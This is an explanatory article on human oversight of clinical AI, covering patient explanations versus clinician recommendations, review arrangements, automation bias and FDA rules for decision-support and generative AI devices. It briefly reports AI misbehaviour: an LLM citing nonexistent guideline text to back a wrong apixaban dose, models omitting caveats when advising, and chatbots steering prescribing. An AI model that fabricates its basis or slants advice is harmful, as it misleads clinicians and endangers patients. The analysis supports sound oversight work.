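# Human oversight of clinical AI: explaining to patients, recommending to clinicians

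## Explaining, recommending and reviewing: the basic ideas

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses information about a patient to help with that patient's care. Some of it does one narrow job, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan. Newer products often run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts. A single LLM can explain a test result to a patient, draft a treatment plan for a doctor, or answer a person's health questions with no doctor involved. Software that gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care is called clinical decision support. If a maker intends its software for diagnosis, treatment or prevention, the law generally treats it as a medical device, and device regulation can apply.

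Most plans for using these systems safely rely on human oversight, meaning that a person can understand, correct, refuse or stop what the AI does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate, carried out by people whom an organisation has assigned and trained for it, and measures its success by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. How much a person can do depends on who they are. A doctor may recognise a bad recommendation, but a patient reading the same words usually has no way to tell.

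### One blood result, three messages

Suppose a patient takes an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, and a routine blood test shows a potassium level of 5.8 millimoles per litre (mmol/l). The kidneys clear potassium from the body, but ACE inhibitors can make it build up, and too much can disturb the heart's rhythm or even stop the heart. *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults*, the UK Kidney Association's guideline (Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), classes a level of 5.5 to 5.9 as mild, 6.0 to 6.4 as moderate and 6.5 or more as severe. It recommends repeating the test within three days of an unexpected mild result outside hospital, and within a day of a moderate one. For a severe result, it recommends immediate admission to hospital.

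An AI system could turn the 5.8 into any of these messages:

- To the patient: "Your potassium is 5.8, which is mildly raised. Your kidneys control potassium, and your blood-pressure tablet can push it up."
- To the patient: "Stop your blood-pressure tablet and have another blood test next week."
- To the doctor: "Unexpected potassium of 5.8. Repeat within three days, check kidney function, and consider a lower dose of the ACE inhibitor."

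The message about kidneys and tablets is a patient-facing explanation, which helps a patient understand a fact, a result or an existing plan without telling them what to do. "Stop your tablet" is action-directing output, which pushes its reader towards a particular action, even if it comes with a disclaimer. The note to the doctor is a clinician-facing recommendation, which proposes a diagnosis, test or treatment to a licensed professional, who decides. The categories can overlap. For example, a recommendation also directs action if it reaches the doctor as a prescription change already filled in and waiting for a signature.

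The patient can check a little of this. They can compare the number with the laboratory report, and they know which tablets they actually take. They may also know things missing from the medical record, such as that they have been vomiting for two days or that another clinic has just given them the antibiotic trimethoprim. Patient.info, a health information site, warns that dehydration in people on such drugs can lead to a dangerous rise in potassium, and Alfonzo and colleagues urge caution with trimethoprim in the same group.

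The patient cannot tell whether the 5.8 reading is accurate. Long storage, too much cooling or the wrong additive in the tube can produce a falsely high reading. Right Decisions' *Hyperkalaemia*, guidance for primary care in Scotland, describes false readings as a common cause of an isolated or unexpected rise, especially in someone with no symptoms and no history of kidney disease. A doctor can look up earlier results and kidney function, order a heart tracing, or ring the laboratory.

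The consequences of an error differ in the same way. The advice "Stop your tablet and retest next week" is wrong in two ways. A week is too long to wait, and for a mild rise in someone who is otherwise well, the guideline suggests closer monitoring and perhaps a lower dose. It recommends withholding the drug during acute illness, or stopping it at 6.0 and above in patients who do not qualify for potassium-lowering medicines. Stopping can also do harm, because these drugs do more than lower blood pressure. EdREN, a kidney-medicine site, lists heart failure and diabetic kidney disease among the conditions in which they prevent the most harm. If the message goes to the patient, the patient may be the only person who sees it. If it goes to the doctor, the doctor may catch the error, but an error the doctor misses reaches the patient with a doctor's authority behind it.

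An explanation can do the most damage, even when it contains no instruction. Suppose a patient's true potassium result is 6.8, which calls for immediate admission, but the software describes it as "mildly raised" and the patient stays at home as a result.

### Why an explanation can act as advice

A person or a training process chooses which facts go into an explanation, and that choice influences what the reader does. Bananas and potatoes contain a good deal of potassium, but York Hospitals' guidance is that general practitioners should not offer dietary advice to patients with raised potassium, because restriction is rarely appropriate outside end-stage kidney disease. A patient who reads about bananas in an explanation will probably stop eating them, and one who reads that the tablet caused their result may skip it. Leaving out the tablet would avoid that risk but withhold the most useful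 fact.

The wording of information matters as well as its selection. *Implicit Framing in Obstetric Counseling Notes* (2026), a study of how clinicians record discussions about birth after a caesarean, builds on earlier findings that people judge equivalent medical information differently depending on how it is presented. It distinguishes a directive style, in which the clinician steers the patient strongly towards one option, from shared decision-making, in which the clinician offers alternatives and asks what the patient prefers, though both styles can rest on the same facts.

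A large experiment in a Chinese hospital gives some idea of how much such steering can affect care. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly gave some patients access to an LLM chatbot before their appointments. Across more than 10,000 outpatient visits, they compared patients with and without access who saw the same physician. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of patients with access used it. Even so, across everyone with access, the likelihood of a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the likelihood of a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

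Physicians still saw these patients and made the decisions, but this did not cancel the effect of the chatbot's slant on prescribing. The shifts came mainly from physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input, which is ordinarily a virtue. The chatbot gave outright recommendations as well as information, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of choosing which facts to present. Chen and colleagues also do not settle whether the patients ended up better off.

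Reassurance can act as a recommendation. The lay summary of the potassium guideline correctly says that most people with a mild or moderate rise can avoid hospital unless they are acutely unwell. An AI explanation that repeats this but omits the three-day repeat test has in effect advised the patient to wait. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not policy or guidance. According to the law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency treats directiveness as a possible continuum: output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not undo the effect.

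Conversations can also drift, a problem the FDA paper raises too, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The patient asks what potassium does, then whether the tablet could be the cause, then whether to take tonight's dose. By then, almost any answer will work as an instruction, even "many people carry on until the repeat test".

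Indirect evidence suggests that models also become less careful as they move from explaining to recommending. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four LLMs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google business scenarios in which two things rose or fell together but the data could not show that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models warned of this in 91.7 to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. When asked for practical advice on the same data, they did so in only 6.7 to 18.3%. A one-sentence request to reconsider brought the warning back in at least 71.4% of cases for every model, so the models were able to give it but usually left it out of their advice. None of the scenarios was medical, and Okumura compared separate prompts, not the stages of one long conversation. If the pattern holds for a blood result, a model would usually mention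 that the sample may be at fault when explaining the result, but not when recommending what to do about it.

### Who reviews, and when

Labeling a message "information" or adding a disclaimer does not determine how it will affect its reader, so it matters a great deal whether and when a clinician reviews it. Current review arrangements differ mostly in their timing and in which messages they cover.

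| Arrangement | What happens to the potassium message | What the clinician can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | A clinician checks each message before it reaches the patient or takes effect | The error itself |
| Live supervision | The AI talks with the patient while a clinician watches and can step in | An error that the clinician notices in time |
| Retrospective review | A clinician checks every message after it has taken effect, perhaps the next morning | Further harm, such as a second day without the tablet |
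| Sampling | A clinician checks only some messages afterwards | Repetition of an error, once a case of it turns up |
| Escalation only | A clinician sees only the cases that the AI hands over | Errors in those cases |
| None | The patient alone reads the message | Nothing |

Sampling is retrospective review of only some of the AI's outputs. Suppose a clinic reads a random one in twenty of its messages, and the AI has a fault that makes it tell some patients to stop their tablets. Each wrong message has a 5% chance of being reviewed. Fifty-nine patients would have to receive such a message before the clinic had a 95% chance of having read at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the error. Sampling is useful for finding common faults, but it does little to protect the first patient who receives a wrong message.

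Escalation, in which the AI hands a case to a clinician or to urgent care, has a different weakness, because the system under review determines what the reviewer sees. If the patient mentions two days of vomiting and the software does not treat it as important, no clinician learns of the case. Setting the software to escalate more often has drawbacks too. Hall Render's summary of the FDA paper lists unnecessary care, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust among the results of over-escalation.

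Other writers sort oversight by the human's place in the process. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human in the loop" for active involvement in each decision and "human on the loop" for a system that runs by itself but lets people intervene in critical decisions. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient; in the systemic layer, a developer monitors the system's performance over many cases and retrains it if performance declines; in the compliance layer, a hospital officer enforces legal and contractual duties. A clinic can have all of these layers at once, but only the real-time layer could have corrected a potassium message before it went out.

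### What makes a check real

A clinician's name on an approval does not prove that the clinician checked what they approved. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Research on oversight suggests several conditions that a reviewer needs.

A reviewer needs enough time to check the AI's work. A doctor with thirty seconds for each draft can correct the tone of the potassium message, but finding last year's result and ringing the laboratory takes minutes. The reviewer also needs to know the medicine and the ways this particular software fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases in which the AI's answer is wrong. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that pathologists who leave routine bone-marrow slides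 to software may lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. This is a plausible prediction rather than a measured result.

The reviewer also needs access to the underlying facts. If the screen shows only the AI's summary, and the summary leaves out the trimethoprim, even a careful doctor will approve the message. The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding the software should not harm a reviewer's career, even where an employer counts how many cases each person clears. Finally, the reviewer needs a way to act on a refusal. A doctor who rejects the draft, for example, must be able to get the patient's blood retested.

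The last condition, an independent view, is perhaps the easiest to lose. The reviewer should form a judgement before seeing the AI's, or at least have some reason to form one. The same book suggests requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Gitau asks for screens that make it easy to disagree. Independence also depends partly on motivation, which no screen can guarantee. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a requirement from earlier work that overseers have "fitting intentions", meaning they are willing to do the job attentively.

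Independence is hard to keep because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the software gives no warning about the trimethoprim and the doctor never looks. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt, as when the software proposes stopping the tablet and the doctor stops it. Skitka and colleagues, cited in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into seeking other information. Better software does not necessarily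 solve the problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases the bias, which leaves clinicians less able to catch the remaining failures. It adds that training and reminders to verify have had little success. Some people in such experiments followed the machine even with the correct information in front of them. Experience helps only in part. In a simulated test by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.

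Four questions therefore apply to any use of clinical AI, whatever its maker calls it:

1. Who reads the output, and what can that person check?
2. How directive is it, judged by its likely effect on the reader and not by its label?
3. Who can stop an error, and does the chance come before or after the patient acts?
4. What evidence is there that the arrangement works?

Evidence on the last question varies in strength. Researchers can test a system on vignettes (written patient cases) or with patient-actors, people trained to play a patient consistently. They can also run it in shadow deployment, where it works on live cases without affecting care, or compare real patients with and without it. Approval records are weaker evidence than they look. If doctors approve 99% of an AI's drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the doctors may have stopped reading them. To find out which, someone has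 to recheck a sample of the approvals or slip in drafts with deliberate mistakes.

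## The US test for software that advises clinicians

In the United States, whether medical-device law applies to software that makes recommendations can depend on who is meant to read them. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 added section 520(o) to the main federal statute on food, drugs and devices, which excludes several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Paragraph (1)(E) excludes software that advises health care professionals, if it meets four criteria. No paragraph excludes software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to patients.

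Software outside the definition of a device can reach clinics without FDA review, while a device may need the agency's clearance or approval first. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may show in some other way that its product satisfies the statute.

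### The four criteria

The legal wording is in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. In plainer terms, software escapes device status under this paragraph if its maker intends it to work as follows:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
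3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern what goes into the software. In one of the FDA's examples, software that turns the chemical reaction in a laboratory analyser into a potassium level fails criterion 1, but the resulting number in the patient's record is medical information, which other software may use. The frequency of measurement also matters. The FDA treats a single glucose result as information but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings also form a pattern, whereas the FDA accepts software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry to suggest several options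 for intravenous fluids. The agency acknowledges that these cases lie on a continuum.

Criteria 3 and 4 concern the person reading the recommendation. The FDA counts as a professional anyone whom a state or other authority licenses, registers or certifies to give care, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists, dentists, social workers and technologists. The law therefore uses a licence as a rough proxy for the ability to judge a recommendation, since a licensed professional may not be an expert in the recommendation's subject, such as potassium.

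### Supporting a judgement or directing it

Under criterion 3, the FDA allows software to inform or influence a professional's decision but not to replace or direct the professional's judgement. Software can list possible next steps or treatment options, ranked or unranked, but it can't give a specific diagnosis or a treatment directive. The note to the doctor about a potassium of 5.8 would probably pass as a set of next steps, but a prescription change that the software had already selected probably would not.

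According to the law firm Covington (2022), the FDA's draft guidance from 2017 and 2019 contained little about criterion 3, and most companies read the criterion broadly. In September 2022 the agency narrowed it. Software now had to offer several options, and a tool that gave a risk score for a disease failed the criterion. The FDA cited automation bias, reasoning in the 2022 text (transcribed by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics) that a user who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without weighing other information.

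That is a sensible worry, but some clinical problems have only one good answer. Covington notes that the 2022 rule seemed to require developers to list several options even in those cases. A developer could have complied by adding options that no competent doctor would choose, which would give doctors more to read without improving their judgement.

In 2026 the FDA kept its reading of criterion 3 but added an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency intends to use enforcement discretion, which means not enforcing device requirements that legally apply. It extends this to several tools that predict risk. These tools are not legally exempt, although *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, describes single-recommendation tools as potential non-devices. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez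 and Newberger, 2026) gives a more exact reading, in which such a tool still fails criterion 3 and the FDA has only chosen not to regulate it. The agency can reverse that choice without an act of Congress.

The exception removes the incentive to pad a list, but it does less to address the original worry that users accept single answers. The FDA dropped its sentence about this, but the guidance contains no evidence that users have stopped doing so. The maker also has to judge, at least at first, whether only one option is appropriate. If the maker is right about most patients but wrong about a particular one, that patient's doctor sees one answer and no sign of an alternative, when a list would have helped.

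### What the clinician must be able to review

Criterion 4 is where the law comes closest to requiring human oversight. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it suits
- the information it needs, how to obtain that information and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested it, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
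- the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, along with any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

Two of the FDA's examples are similar tools that it classifies differently because of the information they give the doctor. Both search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool meets criterion 4 because it provides the full study reports, a short note on the strength of each study, the studies that best match the patient and the warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression tool's ranking might be just as good, but the tool does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. A doctor therefore cannot check the ranking, and the FDA treats the tool as a device.

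The 2026 version requires somewhat less disclosure than its predecessor. Makers can now summarise their general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, and the FDA warns against overloading clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this on behalf of companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, which had found the earlier disclosures close to impossible. Clinicians may also benefit if they are more likely to read a short summary. However, a summary could omit information that a clinician would need to spot an error in the software's advice.

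Software that supports urgent decisions fails criterion 4. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias grows when people must act fast. Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are therefore devices, as is software for deciding whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre. Clinicians can still use these tools, but their own review cannot be the main safeguard, so the FDA keeps its power to examine the software.

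The clearest example is a tool that predicts heart attacks and other cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. If it predicts the risk of future events in general, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. If it uses the same information to give the same doctor a prediction for the next 24 hours, it remains a device under active oversight. A doctor considering long-term risk has time to repeat the blood pressure reading, try another calculator and raise the matter at the next visit, while one considering the risk of an event that night has to decide promptly whether to send the patient to hospital.

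### One antibiotic suggestion, two readers

Another of the FDA's examples is software that suggests a specific approved antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the suggestion goes to a professional and is the only clinically appropriate one, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data, which record how a sample interacts with light, to diagnose a bacterial infection, the FDA actively oversees it as a device. Criterion 1 alone is enough for that result, which also fits the idea that clinicians should be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor can check symptoms and past prescriptions against the record or ask the patient, but few doctors could look at a spectrum and tell whether the software had interpreted it correctly.

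Now suppose the suggestion goes to the patient, with the same drug, the same inputs and the same reasons on the screen. The tool fails criterion 3, because its user is not a health care professional. Under the FDA's general rule, software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The single-recommendation policy does not apply, since it covers only software that meets the other requirements, including a professional user. Giving the patient a list of options or a fuller explanation would not change this result.

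| Version of the antibiotic tool | Legal position | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor sees several suitable drugs and the basis for each | Not a device | It can meet all four criteria |
| A doctor sees one drug, the only appropriate choice | A device that the FDA does not intend to regulate | A specific recommendation fails criterion 3 |
| A doctor sees one drug, which the software chose partly from spectroscopy | A device under oversight | The software analyses a signal |
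| A doctor sees one drug to start immediately for suspected sepsis | A device under oversight | The doctor lacks time to review the basis |
| A patient sees one drug or several | A device, unless another exclusion or policy applies | The reader is not a professional |

The single-drug and spectroscopy versions come from the FDA, and the other rows apply its rules to the same tool.

The difference in how the test treats patients and clinicians may be justified. As with the potassium result, the patient can check some of the inputs but usually not the step from them to a drug, which here depends on local resistance, kidney function and interactions with other medicines. In the United States a patient would normally need a prescription, so a clinician might still catch a mistake. But the patient could take leftover tablets, or ask for the drug by name at the appointment. Chen and colleagues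 found in their Chinese hospital trial that advice to patients can shift what physicians prescribe.

Software that counts as a device can still be allowed, but the FDA may require evidence and review. Under other policies, the agency does not apply these requirements to some low-risk patient software. One of the FDA's examples of a device is a calculator that helps people with diabetes work out an insulin dose before a meal. It fails criterion 3 because it is for patients, and criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical.

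An explanation is harder to classify than a recommendation. A separate paragraph of the U.S. Code excludes from the definition of a device software that displays laboratory results with general background information, regardless of who reads them, unless the maker intends it to interpret the results. A patient website that shows a potassium of 5.8 beside a standard page about potassium would fit that exclusion. A message telling the patient that the result is mildly raised and that their tablet may be the cause recommends nothing, but it looks like interpretation, so the software would probably lose the exclusion. That would not by itself make the software a device, because the maker must also intend a medical purpose.

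### Does a clinician who can check actually check?

While the Cures Act was before Congress, a lawyer named Thompson described the exemption as common sense in Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*. Thompson argued that if a physician can double-check the basis for a recommendation, the software is only supporting the physician's practice. On this view, a tool that shows its sources is like a textbook, which the FDA does not license.

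The argument rests on the assumption that physicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so. Criterion 4 concerns what the maker intends and what information the software provides. It doesn't require makers to show that clinicians open the study reports, or that they catch errors when they do. The FDA adds only that some developers may need usability testing. In several of its examples of software that passes, the FDA simply states that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training". In many clinics that is doubtful. A doctor may have only two minutes for a decision about blood-pressure tablets, even though the decision could wait a week and so isn't time-critical.

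Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that an LLM's recommendations fail criterion 4 if one takes it seriously. The model's explanation of an answer is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached that answer. Its citations may be invented, or may be real papers that do not support the claim. A confidently worded recommendation can also hide the model's uncertainty.

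Xu offers an illustrative composite case. An 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.7 (a sign of reduced kidney function) needs apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The prescribing information calls for a reduced dose of 2.5 milligrams twice a day if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a creatinine of at least 1.5. This patient meets all three. The LLM extracts the age, weight and creatinine correctly but recommends 5 milligrams and cites guideline language that does not exist. The hurried physician finds the rationale convincing and approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

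The objection about hidden reasoning seems too broad. The FDA does not ask clinicians to inspect a model's internal calculations, and a doctor can check an apixaban dose against the label however the software arrived at it. The false citation is a more serious problem because Criterion 4 depends on the basis shown on the screen being genuine, and here it misleads the reviewer. The physician in Xu's case could still have found the mistake in a minute with the drug's label, but being able to review the recommendation was not enough.

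Limited evidence from practice supports the same conclusion. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that physicians reviewing 1,469 records at 16 clinics in Kenya found harmful LLM recommendations in 115 encounters, and that 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. The count doesn't show whether the clinicians checked the advice and agreed with it or never checked it. Trials that deliberately give physicians wrong advice test this more directly.

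Under the U.S. Code, the government can bring exempt software back under device law if it finds that use of the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In deciding, it must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice. It must also publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. This remedy is slow and depends on someone noticing the harm, but makers of exempt software do not have to file the injury and malfunction reports that the FDA requires for devices.

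### The FDA's reasons and its critics

Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that Martin Makary, the FDA commissioner who announced the guidance, presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market* quotes him as adding that the agency had to "adapt with the times" so that developers would know what it wanted. The case is good for single recommendations, because the old rule made it hard to build a tool that followed a clear guideline. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation somewhat ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated can harm patients even when a professional reads it.

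The FDA did not formally consult anyone before publishing the guidance. It used its "Level 2" procedure, which is for minor changes and lets it publish first and take comments afterwards. Arnold & Porter argue that changes of this size look like Level 1, which normally requires a comment period beforehand, and that opponents might challenge the guidance in court on that ground. They add that the FDA may instead have chosen Level 2 because it thought it was changing little. Rene Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, told Fierce Healthcare that the agency had been talking often with companies and advocacy groups. Informal talks are a poor substitute for a public docket, which anyone can read and answer. The FDA held an online meeting about the guidance in March 2026, but accepted questions only in advance.

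The FDA does not define two of the test's most important terms. As Covington points out, it does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is "clinically appropriate". It also does not say when a decision becomes "time-critical". In its examples, predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours is too urgent, while estimating the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant is not. A maker whose software predicts events over the next week has to guess whether that is too urgent. The 2026 revision moved the main discussion of urgency from criterion 3 to criterion 4, and the correction of 29 January removed leftover references under criterion 3, but Covington sees no change in the overall approach.

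Cooley objects to the urgency rule itself, arguing that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That citation is thin, but Dratsch and colleagues' test with radiologists provides clinical evidence of automation bias.

The guidance gives makers of patient tools little beyond the statement that their products are devices. The FDA's earlier drafts had proposed enforcement discretion for some of these tools, according to Covington, but the agency dropped the idea in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026. It says it supports wider access to decision support for patients and refers makers to a list of its existing policies. The list includes a document on the clinical evaluation of software, but the FDA withdrew its own guidance adopting that document on the day it published the new text,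 according to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). The link now leads to the version published by an international regulators' forum.

AI is the oddest omission, given how Makary announced the guidance. The text mentions it once, in a list of methods that a maker might describe to clinicians. Arnold & Porter see some consistency in this, because the FDA asks whether a professional can understand the basis of a recommendation, whatever technique produced it. That test works well enough for a tool with a fixed purpose and known inputs, but it helps much less with a chatbot that can suggest an antibiotic to a doctor in one conversation and to a patient in the next. Makary said in January that the agency was preparing a separate framework for AI, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), and in August the FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI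 devices.

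## The FDA's proposal for judging generative AI devices

The discussion paper of 18 August 2026 concerns medical devices built on generative AI, which produces new text or images. The FDA describes the paper as a request for early input. It is not guidance or policy, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to take the steps discussed. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper has 30 pages and 26 questions, on which the agency took comments until 19 October.

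The FDA starts from the premise that older testing methods may not suit generative AI devices. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, quotes the agency's doubts about "evaluation approaches developed for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs". A tester can check most of what a dose calculator will ever do, but nobody can list everything patients might type into a chatbot, and the chatbot may give different answers to the same question.

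### Two axes of risk

The FDA is considering a grid with two axes. The activity axis measures how independently a software function acts. The consequence axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes. The examples below are the FDA's, as reported by Innolitics and by a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

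| Position on the activity axis | Examples with milder consequences | Examples with graver consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event (the summaries give no level of consequence) | |
| Action-directing information | Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advising on a change of long-acting insulin, or on whether chest pain needs the emergency department |
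| Action under a clinician's supervision | The actions in the row below, with a clinician overseeing them | |
| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The strep and stroke examples show what the second axis adds. A needless course of antibiotics usually does limited harm, but a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding. The insulin and chest-pain examples matter more for patient-facing software, because in them a product that only produces text ranks among the riskier ones.

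The order of the activity axis is open to question. It ranks software that prescribes under a clinician's supervision as riskier than software that tells a patient to change an insulin dose, even though the clinician can stop the prescription and the patient may be the only person who sees the insulin advice. The FDA presumably treats the advice as information because the patient still has to decide whether to act on it, but making that decision is not the same as checking the advice.

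The FDA partly makes up for this on the consequence axis. It is considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an output, and Innolitics reads it as willing to move such functions up that axis. According to Crowell & Moring, the same could apply to laboratory-test, measurement and signal-processing functions, even non-directive ones, because their users often cannot verify the result. The FDA also asks about tools for generalists rather than specialists. Arnold & Porter report that the agency links this concern to the independent-review criterion in the statutory test for clinicians' software.

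The consequence axis is an odd place to account for who reads the output, because a wrong insulin dose does the same damage whoever reads it first. The reader affects the chance that somebody catches the error, and the grid has no axis for that. Adding one would make the grid harder to use, but it would separate two problems with different remedies. A maker can limit what the software advises on to reduce the harm of an error, and can add a reviewer to reduce the chance that it goes unnoticed.

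### Where informing becomes directing

For patient-facing software, a great deal depends on the border between the first two positions. Because the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum, a maker cannot stay on the safe side by avoiding certain verbs or adding a disclaimer. Compare three replies to a man who reports chest pain:

- "Chest pain has many causes, including indigestion and heart attacks."
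- "Chest pain with sweating, at your age, is often a heart attack."
- "People with your symptoms are safest in an emergency department within the hour."

None of them contains an instruction, but few people would stay at home after the last one. Adding "talk to your doctor" to it could even be dangerous if the man waits until Monday for his doctor's office to open.

This approach protects patients but gives makers no fixed rule for which products the FDA regulates. Crowell & Moring advises companies to reassess products they had considered outside the FDA's authority, including patient-facing products they describe as educational.

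Because conversations can drift across the border, the FDA is considering assessing whole realistic conversations instead of single replies. Someone has to decide which conversations are realistic. A frightened patient who asks the same question five times, hoping for a different answer, is unusual, but a small mistake could matter for such a patient.

The FDA counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary escalations as errors. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who tell a chatbot about chest pain are having a heart attack. A chatbot that sends all 1,000 to hospital misses none of the heart attacks but causes 990 needless trips. If testers counted only missed emergencies, it would get a perfect score, even though its users would soon learn to ignore it.

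### Benchmarking: an exam for the finished product

The FDA would gather evidence on generative AI devices in a way modelled on how medicine assesses doctors, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. Doctors sit exams, which can't cover every patient they will meet, then practise under supervision and face further assessment during their careers. The corresponding steps for software are benchmarking, clinical confirmation and monitoring after release. Some academics want to go further and license AI as a clinician, but the FDA would adapt this staged assessment to device law.

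The test covers the finished product, set up as people will use it, rather than the foundation model (the general-purpose AI model underneath). This is because the maker's instructions, reference sources and limits can lead the same model to produce cautious output in one product and reckless output in another.

A hypothetical chatbot on a hospital's patient website explains blood results as soon as the laboratory releases them and answers follow-up questions, with no clinician reading the conversation. When it explains a potassium of 5.8, it is near the non-directive end of the activity axis. If the patient asks about tonight's tablet, its output moves towards directing action. If the result is 6.8, it ought to be directive, because the patient needs to go to hospital. The same product therefore falls in several places on the grid, and a sensible maker would prepare evidence for the riskiest.

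Benchmarking means running the product on many test cases outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a maker would choose the ones that fit its device. The right-hand column gives example tests for the potassium chatbot.

| Element | What testers look for | A test for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Late escalation, false reassurance, needless alarm | Does it send a patient with 6.8 to hospital, and a well patient with 5.8 for a repeat test? |
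| Staying within scope | Drift, manipulation, hidden instructions in the input, refusal of proper questions | After ten friendly questions, does it start advising on tonight's tablet? |
| Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence, especially where evidence is disputed or out of date | Does it mention that the sample may be at fault? |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, interactions, special groups of patients | Does it know that trimethoprim adds to the risk? |
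| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, conclusions reached too early | Does it ask about vomiting and new medicines? |
| Handling numbers | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Does it question a potassium of 58? |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, automation bias | Can a weak reader tell when the repeat test is due? |
| Robustness | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions, and in long conversations | Do "Is 5.8 bad?" and "Should I worry about K 5.8?" get the same advice? |
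| Subgroups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy | Does it understand a patient who writes in dialect? |
| Agentic skills | Safe planning, noticing failed tools, human checks before irreversible steps | If it can book blood tests, does it notice that a booking has failed? |

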